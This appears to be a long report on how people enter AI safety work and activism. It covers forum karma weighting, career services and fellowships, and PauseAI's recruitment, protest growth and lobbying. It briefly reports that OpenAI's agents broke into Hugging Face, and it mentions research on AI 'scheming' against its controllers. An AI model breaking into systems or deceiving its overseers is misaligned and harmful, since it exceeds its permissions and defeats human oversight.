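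Even a large rise in an issue's priority can fade. The share of voters who called abortion very important to their vote rose from 43% before the Supreme Court's decision to 56% in August 2022, then fell to 46% by October 2026. Terrorism had fallen further by August 2026, when less than 1% of Americans named it as the country's top problem.

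## LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the route into AI safety careers

Few voters rank AI among their top issues, but the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) estimates that a few thousand people now work on the risks from advanced AI. Many of them entered the field through a connected set of web forums, student groups, courses and career services.

LessWrong, the oldest of the forums, opened in 2009 to host Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many prominent researchers say his writing, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, drew them into AI safety. The Effective Altruism Forum belongs to a related movement, whose members look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The movement began with causes such as malaria nets, deworming pills and kidney donation. It now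 counts extinction from AI among its main concerns, and its donors fund much of the work on AI safety.

### Whose votes count

Anyone can open an account on either forum and write. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and a member's karma is roughly the total of the votes that other people have given their writing. Members with more karma cast heavier votes. On the scale in LessWrong's *Vote strength*, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 points once a member has 1,000 karma. Members can also hold the button down to cast a "strong" vote, which can be worth much more:

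| Member's karma | Points per strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

The first 1,000 karma adds 5 points to a strong vote, while the next 499,000 adds only 10. The Effective Altruism Forum uses the same software. A member complained in *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* that insiders there had up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. Another member had already noted that nobody on that forum had reached 25,000 karma, so on this scale the heaviest vote was then worth 9 points.

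Even so, a few regulars can outvote a crowd. Suppose ten new readers give a comment an ordinary upvote, and two members with 5,000 karma strongly downvote it:

score = (10 × 1) − (2 × 8) = −6

High-scoring posts stay near the top of the front page, and the software hides comments with very low scores unless a reader clicks on them. A contributor to *Vote power should scale with karma*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that reasonable comments about animal welfare sank after a couple of heavy downvotes. Another replied that weighted votes keep moderation manageable and that posts with negative scores usually deserve them.

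Weighted votes also stop a rush of new members from swamping the site's culture, which one LessWrong user recalls as part of their original purpose. This makes sense if regulars are better judges than newcomers, but it also protects any mistake the regulars share. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that members with the most karma are usually the most committed to the movement, so their extra voting weight amplifies groupthink that would exist anyway.

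The effect of weighted voting depends largely on how sparingly users cast strong votes. One LessWrong user reviewed six weeks of their own voting and found that they had cast strong votes on no more than about 2% of comments. But they often cast them during community controversies, when pressure to conform is likely to be greatest. Neither side of the argument has offered much data. Either forum could recalculate its old rankings with every vote counted equally, which would show how many posts the weighting had moved up or down.

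Researchers also have the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Transformer reports that new members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, and that a job in AI alignment is not enough.

### An open forum on Reddit

Reddit counts every vote equally. Its main forum on existential risk from AI, r/ControlProblem, is named after the problem of keeping control of an AI smarter than people. It had 21,816 subscribers around the end of 2024, when the 80,000 Hours newsletter had over 560,000.

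The forum's posts at that time varied. A film-maker asked for help imagining a realistic AI catastrophe. Someone else argued that even Microsoft's chatbot understands that "don't be an ass" has nothing to do with donkeys, so a much smarter AI would surely not take an order to make paperclips literally. Another post was about whether people working on AI safety should put off dating.

The forum is open but not neutral. Its rules tell newcomers to read an introduction before posting, and single out people who claim to have solved the problem or who dismiss it. Nobody seems to have published a systematic analysis of the forum's content, and a few days of posts give only an impression of what its members discuss.

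### How ideas leave the forums

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the forums alongside career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and takes a job building language models. In the evenings she reads safety research on the same forums. Ideas spread as members take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations and bring their vocabulary with them.

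One example is "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), the name for AI designing its own successors. Yudkowsky's early writings on it helped bring researchers into the field. By November 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) could expect readers to know the abbreviation when it asked in a headline whether Anthropic was "on the cusp of RSI".

Stranger ideas also spread. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) discusses LessWrong in connection with Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help to build it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has warned on LessWrong that some claims made there lead established academics to see its users as confident beginners. But alignment researchers also publish serious findings on the site, sometimes before or instead of submitting them to a journal, because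 they can get detailed comments within days.

### From a post to a job

Ryan, who co-leads a research fellowship called MATS, first read LessWrong and the Harry Potter story at school. He began to expect human-level AI soon only in about 2020, when he came across the idea again through effective altruism. During a physics doctorate he helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland, where his interests moved from climate change to nuclear winter and then to AI. He took an early online course in AI safety and applied to two research institutes, which turned him down. He then joined the pilot round of MATS, met future colleagues at a workshop in Berkeley, and sent the organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and they invited him to help run it.

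*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya, tells eight stories of how people came to work on AI safety. Catherine, for instance, found 80,000 Hours through a web search before starting university, then joined the effective altruism group at Oxford and argued about AI with friends there. After two fellowships, Catherine applied for a job at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is the largest funder of AI safety work and Asya's employer. The stories are all about people who already do work Asya considers valuable, so they illustrate how people succeed but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

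In a larger survey in 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without giving them a list of options. University groups came first (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and Yudkowsky's writing (11%). Only 4% named LessWrong and 3% the Effective Altruism Forum.

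These figures probably understate the forums' influence, since someone who read Yudkowsky on LessWrong might credit him rather than the website. They still suggest that meeting people matters a great deal. Asya speculates that events lead people to seriously consider changing careers after years of following the subject online with detachment. Student groups are cheap to start. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author Scott Alexander came to prominence on LessWrong, was advertising student meetups in cities including Seville and Pittsburgh in September 2026.

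The survey questioned people who had entered the field or were close to it, and left out those who attended the same groups but did nothing more. A larger sample would not fix this. Coefficient Giving also had an interest in the result, because 60% of respondents named a programme it was funding.

### Readers, callers and people with new jobs

80,000 Hours publishes figures for most stages of the route. In 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, they were:

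| Stage | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Visits to the website | 6,610,707 |
| Clicks on job vacancies | 961,519 |
| Newsletter subscribers at the end of the year | 562,535 |
| Applications for career advice | 9,444 |
| Advice calls | 1,317 |
| People known to have found a position through the job board | 142 |

The rows don't follow one group of people through the stages, since one person can make many visits and may find a job without ever asking for advice. The number of positions is also too low, because 80,000 Hours often doesn't hear when someone is hired. Its *Half-year update* reports that a later survey of employers revealed about 181 more placements. The true number of positions may be about three times as high, but even 426 would be few compared with half a million subscribers, and some are fellowships or volunteer roles.

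The organisation has learned that a larger audience doesn't necessarily produce more career changes. It spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertising and sponsored YouTube videos, while its newsletter list grew from 279,000 at the end of 2022 to over 560,000 at the end of 2024. An internal review in 2025 found that the adverts were not attracting enough promising people for the money. The organisation cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million and put more effort into making its own videos.

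BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses in AI safety, began as reading groups at Cambridge University in 2021. It says on its *About us* page that it has trained more than 10,000 people, counting everyone who has taken a course, whether or not they finished it. BlueDot has also awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's first 7,000 students now have full-time AI safety roles. It doesn't credit the courses with all of these careers, but says that if a course made each person about 10% more likely to enter the field, that would be equivalent to causing nearly 100 careers.

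The 10% is a guess, but BlueDot's records from 2022 allow a rough check. Its founders traced the 342 people they had admitted to a course that year. Only 18 already worked on AI safety when they were accepted, and 123 did so later. Of the 105 who had moved, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The founders believed that most of the other 20 would not have entered it without the course. "Most of 20" means between 11 and 19 people:

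lowest share of careers caused = 11 / 123 = 9%

highest share of careers caused = 19 / 123 = 15%

Those shares of 1,000 people in AI safety roles come to about 90 to 150 careers, or 1% to 2% of the 7,000 students. The guess of 10% therefore looks reasonable, though the course may also have helped some of the 85 find work sooner. But the founders were judging their own course, partly from what former students told them. They could have learned more by tracing the 108 of their 450 applicants who did not get a place.

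The figure of 1,000 also needs care because *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that the whole field had "over a thousand" full-time workers in 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017. If both numbers were based on the same definition, nearly everyone in the field would have taken a BlueDot course. BlueDot probably counts a wider range of jobs, or the field has grown a lot since that estimate.

Many people who try to enter AI safety don't get a job in it. According to Transformer, MATS received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, and its admission rate is almost as low as Harvard's. Some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but employers say few have the skills they need. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, a funding appeal for a 14-week technical course, describes a "massive gap" between introductory courses and the ability to do research. The appeal also mentions BlueDot's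 plan to train 100,000 people, which could increase competition for places.

Another criticism is that recruits may recruit others instead of working on the problem. *Now what?*, a LessWrong post, calls this "the classic EA pyramid scheme argument" and points out that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. So far, recruits seem more likely to go into research than recruitment. Two training organisations estimated that about 2,000 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in all other kinds of fellowship, and groups that train newcomers struggle to hire staff.

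### "We need literally everybody"

80,000 Hours used to recommend careers in many fields, including global health and animal welfare. In 2025 it announced, in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, which it thought companies might plausibly build within a decade. Its May 2026 strategy still described its audience as English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45 and "unusually high in ability".

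By November it was also addressing a much larger audience, and on the 25th it published a list of seven projects that "millions can help with". Five days later the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez asked listeners to spend 2027 working on AI safety, even if that meant leaving jobs in which they were saving children's lives. She had previously answered such questions with "Yeah, maybe", but now she wanted people to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

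Her argument depends on timing. She thinks AI companies could soon hand most AI research to their own models, and that humans might lose control for good within 12 to 18 months. In a one-year period, someone who needs three months to change jobs would have nine useful months, and each month of delay would use up a ninth of them.

If the danger is ten years away, however, a month's delay uses up less than 1% of the useful time, and a doctor could finish a vaccine trial before switching. Rodriguez concedes that there may be more time than she fears. She adds that her colleagues often see people drop out once they learn how much work the change requires. She also discloses that Coefficient Giving funds both 80,000 Hours and some of the groups she recommends. Her advice is strongest for people who already share her forecast and have skills that employers lack. Others would give up useful work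 for a doubtful benefit.

Astral Codex Ten had made a gentler appeal in September. It began with openings for specialists, including grants of up to $20 million for new organisations and an institute that hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January. Alexander then asked what everyone else could do. He admitted that he was still looking for a good answer and offered a "boring boilerplate list" of steps, most of which require no change of career. Readers could write to their representatives, join PauseAI, pledge to attend a march, go to a local meetup or ask 80,000 Hours for advice. He also suggested small donations to political candidates, because some can't accept money from the large foundations.

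### The charge of insularity

Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics were once as suspicious of the field as they might be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Duncan makes a similar comparison and notes that Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, has called himself a "village priest". More serious criticism concerns who funds, conducts and checks the research.

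Much of the money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Transformer reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has personal ties to this funder. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whose wife advises Coefficient Giving on AI, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Transformer found no sign of widespread bad faith, but argued that such ties at least create the appearance of conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder too.

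There is less evidence about demographics. Transformer calls the community "homogeneous" and says it is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues often live together or date one another, but it gives no figures for sex, race or class. The age range and language in the 80,000 Hours strategy describe the people it tries to reach. Of the eight people in Asya's stories, two came through a group at Harvard and one through Oxford's. This is consistent with a narrow route, but eight chosen examples can't establish that the route is narrow.

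80,000 Hours replies that its audience is much wider than effective altruism. In a job advert of August 2026, it said that roughly half of the people hired for the roles its headhunters tried to fill had never been in its database. This is some evidence that recruitment isn't limited to a closed circle, although some of those hired may still have belonged to the same social circles.

Group conformity is hard to prove, because people may agree for good reasons. Critics point to research on "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people who control it. One group of researchers has compared this work to 1970s studies of whether apes could use language, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what they saw. They noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected superintelligence soon. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI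 Safety, has blamed a fashion for studying the inner workings of AI models partly on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and allied funders. His complaint is also evidence that prominent people in the field disagree in public.

Members defend their habits mainly by saying they save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it much easier to take on someone he knows than to vet a stranger. Peer review in computer science also has its own problems, since overworked reviewers sometimes hand the job to a chatbot.

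Speed is a good reason to publish online before a journal approves the work, but a weaker excuse for avoiding outside critics, who can read an online paper as quickly as anyone else. When Krueger asked AI safety researchers why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues, some said they were too busy, but others said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to break their own systems, so that outsiders could challenge a claim without knowing the people who made it. This could expose weak research fairly quickly, but would do little to change who gets jobs and grants.

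## PauseAI and how it turns online sign-ups into volunteers

Anyone can join PauseAI by filling in a form. It looks for people who will hand out leaflets, write to a politician or carry a placard past an office building. This is much less than is asked of people pursuing AI safety careers, who are seeking full-time jobs that many applicants never get.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause. He had begun to worry about extinction after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he put his job as head of a software company on hold to organise other worried people. A handful of them held the first protest that month, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. By October the group was planning protests in seven places across six countries, according to *Tomorrow the largest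 AI safety protest ever*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In May 2024 its members protested in thirteen countries before a government summit on AI in Seoul.

### A pause with no end date

PauseAI wants governments to sign a treaty that would stop developers from training the most advanced general AI until people can make it safe and subject to democratic control. In September 2025 it removed the word "temporary" from the call for a pause in its public statement, because some people took the word as a prediction that the pause would be short. PauseAI still wanted the pause to last until those conditions were met, however long that took.

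In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), Joseph Miller, who suspended his doctoral studies at Oxford to run the British group, explains how the treaty would work. A new international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Governments could enforce its decisions because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A large enough group of countries could also veto the release of a superhuman AI, so countries that feared being left out could demand a fair share of the benefits. Once researchers had solved alignment, the agency would control any superhuman AI before its release and could use it to enforce the treaty.

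That last step would give one agency enormous power, with the veto as the main protection against misuse. Enforcement through chips would also become harder if more countries learned to make them. Miller leaves these details to organisations such as MIRI, which drafts treaty texts. In the meantime, his group supports smaller measures, such as making developers liable for harm their AI causes, partly because this helps it gain credibility with politicians.

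### From web form to volunteer

PauseAI Global, the international organisation, runs the main website and a server on Discord, a chat service where communities can set up their own channels. Most of the group's work takes place there. PauseAI divides its international volunteers into project teams, each with a leader, a Discord channel and a shared folder. National groups organise protests, lobbying and press work in their own countries. PauseAI Global gives them leaflets, coaching and small grants, and expects them to follow its strategy, adapted to local conditions.

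PauseAI sets out the path for newcomers on its website. Someone hears about the group from a news story, a podcast or a search engine and visits the site, where every page directs visitors to a form that asks where they live and how they could help. Anyone who fills it in becomes a member and receives an invitation to the Discord server. The server is open enough that the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had posted there.

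A volunteer from the onboarding team then writes to the new member and offers a one-to-one call. The caller suggests joining a local group, starting one or working on a project team. A member who finds a team and signs an agreement formally becomes a volunteer and can have a PauseAI email address. Volunteers have therefore at least spoken to someone and agreed to do some work, whereas becoming a member only requires filling in a form.

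The British group also has its own volunteer website, Catalyse, which offers simple tasks first and larger projects later. The group uses talks and conferences to recruit protesters, because people sign up more readily to hear a speaker than to march. Organisers can then ask them to register for the event and the protest at the same time.

PauseAI runs training weekends called PauseCon for people who want to organise others. About 60 volunteers attended the first one, in London in June 2025. According to Miller, it energised members of PauseAI Germany, who then organised a petition that 150 German professors signed. It also inspired another volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, to propose and pay for the second PauseCon, which took place in Brussels in February 2026 and ended with a public conference in the European Parliament.

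In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a LessWrong post about PauseAI, a volunteer in Australia describes how hard the first steps can be without such help. The volunteer, who works in IT, spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician. When they met a politician's assistant, the assistant said that AI policy was not the MP's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. The volunteer, who had seen polls in which four-fifths of people were concerned about AI's negative effects, left "confused and demoralised".

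PauseAI Australia now gives newcomers sample emails to send to politicians and compares the replies that different versions get. An experienced volunteer can join newcomers at their first meeting or go in their place. A volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending just one letter. These are only a few stories, but they suggest that some worried people don't contact politicians because they don't know how to start, a problem that a group like PauseAI can solve with fairly few resources.

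PauseAI advises the founders of national groups to look for recruits in effective altruism and AI safety circles. This is an efficient way to find the first ten members, but they won't be a random cross-section of the worried public, and many may already belong to the forums and student groups.

### Members, sign-ups and active volunteers

PauseAI grew fastest in the late summer of 2026. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. These figures come from a Guardian report republished by Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine site. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, an article on the Croatian site Srednja.hr, also credits the Guardian but gives 681 as the total number of volunteers instead of one week's sign-ups.

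*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), a local newspaper article, reported on 18 September that "tens of thousands" of people had signed up to the campaign in recent days. This can't refer to the same forms, since PauseAI's worldwide total for the week of Coxon's warning was under 700. The number may include petition signatures or new social media followers, or it may be a mistake. The Guardian's figure is more credible because it is exact and covers a stated period.

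| What PauseAI or its organisers counted | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Members worldwide | over 600 | September 2025 |
| People who had signed its statement | over 700 | September 2025 |
| People on the Discord server | over 2,000 | undated |
| Volunteers worldwide | over 100 | undated |
| Volunteer sign-ups in a typical week | about 100 | after the July 2026 break-in |
| Volunteer sign-ups in the week of Coxon's resignation | 681 | September 2026 |
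| British volunteers who work behind the scenes | about 20 | first half of 2026 |
| British volunteers who reliably turn up | about 100 | first half of 2026 |

In a single week, PauseAI received more sign-ups than the membership it had reported after more than two years. But the great majority of its earlier supporters had joined the Discord server without going on to do regular work. The undated and probably old figures on PauseAI's achievements page show about one volunteer for every 20 people on the server. If people who signed up in September 2026 became volunteers at the same rate, the busiest week would have produced about 34. The real number could be higher, because someone who fills in a form offering to help is probably keener than someone who joins a chat server.

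The news also affected existing members. Maxime Fournes, a mathematician and AI engineer and the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the Guardian that many volunteers had suddenly decided to give much more time. That could matter more than the sign-ups, since existing volunteers already know what to do.

The British figures, which Miller gave in reply to a reader's question, show how little regular work may lie behind a visible campaign. About 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. Those 20 volunteers would have given at least 60 hours a month between them, which is less than half of one full-time job, although some must have done much more. PauseAI US, the separate American organisation, has advertised for volunteers to run local groups for 5 to 10 hours a week. Two or three such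 people would match the British minimum.

Paid staff do a large share of the work. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. A 2025 grant from the Future of Life Institute allowed PauseAI to advertise four paid posts, including those of the British and French group leaders. PauseAI Global then covered all of the British group's costs, but could promise this only until the end of June 2026, and Miller wrote that he had no money beyond that date. National groups now have to raise their own funds.

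Miller hopes eventually to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers in Britain, who would lobby MPs as persistently as American sugar producers lobby Congress. He imagines 20 of them in each constituency, all asking to meet their MP together. With 650 constituencies, that would take 13,000 people. If five hours a month counts as dedicated, he puts the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society at about 20% with the group's current staff, or 50% with ten staff. Going from 100 volunteers to 10,000 requires between six and seven doublings, which would take almost four years even at the growth rate Miller claims for protests.

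### Do the protests double every seven months?

Miller claims that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled about every seven months. He told Foot that only two people came to the first one, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Michael, a reader who supports the group and wants donors to fund it, questioned the doubling claim in the comments on Miller's post and gave his own estimates for later protests.

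| PauseAI UK protest | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| First protest, 2023 | 2 |
| November 2023 | 20 |
| May 2024 | 20 |
| February 2025 | unusually low |
| June 2025 | 40 or 75 |
| February 2026 | 150 for PauseAI alone; 300 at the peak; 500 over the whole day |
| November 2026 | "hundreds", or about 1,000 |

Michael's comment gives both figures for June 2025. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* says a few dozen people came, which is closer to the lower figure.

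Michael's main objection concerns the London march of February 2026, which PauseAI UK organised with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's existing harms. Miller had written that the two groups were equally represented. If so, only about 150 of the 300 marchers were there for a pause. Michael's series of turnout figures for people who wanted a pause was therefore 20, 20, 40 and 150, which is flat at first and then jumps. He thought this was not clearly exponential growth.

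The claim can be checked with a simple formula:

doubling time = months between two protests / log₂( later turnout / earlier turnout )

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Turnout of 300 is 15 times as high as turnout of 20, which takes 3.9 doublings. Here are the results for the 27 months from November 2023 to February 2026, and for the 21 months from May 2024:

| Start | If 300 marched for PauseAI | If 150 did |
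|---|---|---|
| 20 people, November 2023 | 6.9 months | 9.3 months |
| 20 people, May 2024 | 5.4 months | 7.2 months |

So seven months is a reasonable estimate, but five and nine are too. Each result depends on just two protests, and nobody counted either crowd precisely.

Miller replied that Michael's comments were "basically valid" and that he had not meant seven months as a serious, specific number. His point was that the protests were growing at an increasing rate. He also defended some of his data. He thought 150 was too low for PauseAI in February 2026 because many marchers supported both groups. The crowd was too large for anyone to see all at once, and Pull the Plug had estimated 500.

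Miller added that online sign-ups, which covered only PauseAI's supporters, showed a similar trend. Michael's own figures support Miller's claim. A little over 100 people registered for the June 2025 protest, and 227 registered for the February march eight months later. That is a doubling time of just under seven months, though this estimate is again based on only two data points.

Miller said the February 2025 protest was small because he had been busy, and that attendance always depends heavily on how much work goes into organising. This weakens his case, because PauseAI UK has gained money and staff since then, so some of the growth may be due to better organising rather than rising public concern. If the group stopped hiring, growth could slow even if people became more worried.

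The November 2026 march was the first test of the trend since Miller published it. After nearly nine months, a seven-month doubling would turn 300 marchers into about 700, or 150 into about 360. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* both report "hundreds", which fits either prediction. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site about a different march, reports around 1,000. That figure would mean the protests grew faster than Miller claimed, but nothing in the other two reports suggests that the crowd reached 1,000. The march also came ten weeks after Coxon's warning, so even a crowd that size might reflect an exceptional year rather than a steady trend.

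### A million marchers

One of Miller's two scenarios for success ends with a million people marching on Westminster and the prime minister agreeing to open talks on a pause. Growing from 300 marchers to a million takes 11.7 doublings. If turnout doubled every seven months, that would take 82 months, until December 2032. The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If PauseAI's true starting point was 150 and turnout doubles every 9.3 months, it would reach a million in late 2035. With a starting point of 300 and a doubling time of 5.4 months, it would do so in 2031.

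Miller's scenario doesn't rely on doubling alone, however. He imagines that a serious AI disaster, short of extinction, suddenly frightens millions of people, and that PauseAI has the volunteers and mailing lists ready to bring them onto the streets. Michael worked out that steady doubling would produce a crowd of only about 10,000 by early 2029, when one forecast suggests that AI might outperform top human experts. The disaster would have to multiply that by 100. He then made a rough estimate of the whole plan's chance of success:

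chance of success = chance that doubling continues × chance of a large enough warning × chance that the government acts

= 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Miller objected that the last two chances are linked, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. He also put the chance of a large enough warning at 0.3. He gave no exact figure for the chance that the government would then act, but if it were 0.5, the overall chance would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%. That is 15 times Michael's estimate, and both figures depend on guesses that nobody can test in advance. Michael also pointed out that a crowd of that size might gather without PauseAI, and that a British decision might not lead to a treaty.

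Extending the trend is also a problem because early growth in a tiny group is a poor guide to growth in a large one. Miller pictures the public as a bell curve, in which a few people become worried on slight evidence, a few need overwhelming evidence, and most are in between. As AI improves, more people become worried. In this model, their number grows very quickly at first and then more slowly. When the line between worried and unworried people moves from three standard deviations above the average to two, the number of worried people multiplies by 17. The next step of the same size multiplies it by 7, and the one after that by 3. Protests could still keep doubling for a while if the evidence arrived faster and faster.

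British opinion also suggests that a lack of concern is no longer the main problem. In Politico's September poll, about half of British adults wanted a pause. That is tens of millions of people, and perhaps one in 50,000 of them joined the November march. Miller seems to agree, as he leaves mass persuasion to other organisations and says that PauseAI's role is to get people who are already concerned to act.

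### What British politicians have done

PauseAI UK is small but has had some success with politicians. In August 2025 it published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment, and 63 politicians eventually signed it. Time magazine reported that the company had not let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter appeared, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller mentions this but rightly doesn't claim credit, since Google may have had other reasons for the change.

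In December 2025 the group helped to organise a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs discuss subjects without passing laws. The group sent a memo to all MPs and drafted some of the speeches. When Michael asked how many MPs had used its notes, Miller named three: Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam.

Mohamed went furthest, proposing one of PauseAI UK's amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and asking the group for advice when he had a chance to question ministers. The changes the group wanted included a way to tell the AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. Lake did not propose an amendment but kept in contact with the group. At the time of the exchange, Miller was still asking other MPs to support Mohamed's amendment, so its chances were unclear.

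Other events had a smaller audience than their descriptions imply. Miller wrote in his post that a film screening in Parliament "helped to inform MPs and Peers" about possible AI laws. When Michael asked how many came, Miller recalled two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five assistants. His open answer suggests that the organisation was not trying to look bigger than it is, but readers who saw only the list of achievements would have formed a different impression.

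On this evidence, PauseAI UK can get its arguments into speeches and its wording in front of Parliament. Three MPs out of 650 is a useful start for a group with 20 regular helpers, but far from enough to change a law, let alone secure a treaty. MPs who sign a letter about one company's broken promise are also not endorsing a global pause.

In 2025, PauseAI volunteers were among many people who urged US senators to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, a margin too wide for any one group's letters to have decided the result.

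### Who joins, and who might take over

In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a maths teacher who helped found PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. When Miller handed out leaflets outside Brixton tube station in London, people told him about mental decline in schools and careless work in offices. Those who talked about AI "killing everyone" were mostly young.

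PauseAI welcomes these recruits. Miller thinks worrying about jobs or autonomous weapons is a good first step towards worrying about extinction. An AI safety researcher complained in the same comments that the British group had strayed too far from the subject of extinction, but the placards at its November march included "AI is an extinction threat" and "Just don't build AGI". Miller also sees the name as a safeguard, because a group called PauseAI would find it hard to settle for anything weaker than a pause.

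Another commenter passed on a more worrying argument, that people who are angry about AI could become a powerful political force, but the activists who bring them together have little political experience and might lose control to more skilled operators. AI companies, for example, could set up a body to police themselves, win it a role in enforcing a ban, and use it to stop their competitors while continuing their own research. The commenter compared this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American agency that was meant to restrain the railways and may have ended up protecting them from competition.

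PauseAI organisers accept that this could happen. They argue that a precise demand makes any substitute easier to spot, and that well-trained volunteers are harder to mislead than a crowd that gathers only for occasional actions. One director of PauseAI Australia gives the example of a volunteer who suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies. Within minutes of hearing the idea, a representative of another national group with experience of climate campaigns warned that companies could use such guidelines to make themselves look responsible.

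That is encouraging, but it happened in a meeting of committed organisers. The danger would be greater after the kind of disaster Miller imagines, when a million newcomers might accept the first reassuring offer. Other commenters replied that even a flawed agreement could slow the race between companies, and that anger about AI is growing whether or not PauseAI tries to direct it. The second reply is stronger, because a public without an organised demand would be at least as easy to mislead. The risk of a takeover is still a reason to prepare for one.

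### Two organisations with one name

Americans who want to join PauseAI have to choose between two organisations, PauseAI Global and PauseAI US. The British, French and German groups belong to a federation with PauseAI Global, but PauseAI US has its own leaders and money. Astral Codex Ten reported in September 2026 that the two had "recently split acrimoniously". This was a breakdown in relations, since PauseAI US was already legally separate and had only worked with the other groups informally.

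PauseAI and PauseAI US seem to agree on the main goal. Both want a treaty to prevent AI smarter than humans until people know how to make it safe. PauseAI US focuses more on federal and state laws, and relies on local volunteers to put pressure on lawmakers.

Much of the public argument is about Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, and her posts on X. One commenter on the LessWrong post accused her of unjustified personal attacks on the commenter and others, and said both organisations had refused to object. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, took PauseAI Global's side and called the Americans "hostile and annoying", but not monsters. He did not explain what caused the break.

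Elmore has said that her posts represent the worldview of PauseAI US, so she evidently sees them as part of the campaign. Another commenter who spent time reading them liked much of what Elmore wrote, because she understood effective altruism well but thought independently of it. There is a reasonable case for an outspoken group like this. People in AI safety share funders, friends and sometimes homes with employees of AI companies, and a campaigner who wants to stay on good terms with all of them may hesitate to criticise them. Her critics could accept the need for independence and still object to personal attacks.

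PauseAI Global has tried to distance itself from PauseAI US by describing it as a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach. Its critics doubt this can work while both use the same name, since the public will credit or blame them together. The commenter who complained about Elmore also thought Global should tell donors more about how closely the two were linked early on. The commenter would not donate to either, but had told others with different priorities that donating to PauseAI US made sense.

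Alexander advised Americans to ask Global about its progress in expanding to the United States, put up with the flaws of PauseAI US, or join a smaller group called StopTheRace. If Global opens an American branch, two groups with almost the same name and demand will compete for the same recruits. Changing one of the names would end the confusion, but neither group has much reason to give up its own. Miller calls the name a crucial asset because people who become worried about AI and search for something to do find PauseAI without further effort on its part.

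## Video creators and online letter-writing campaigns

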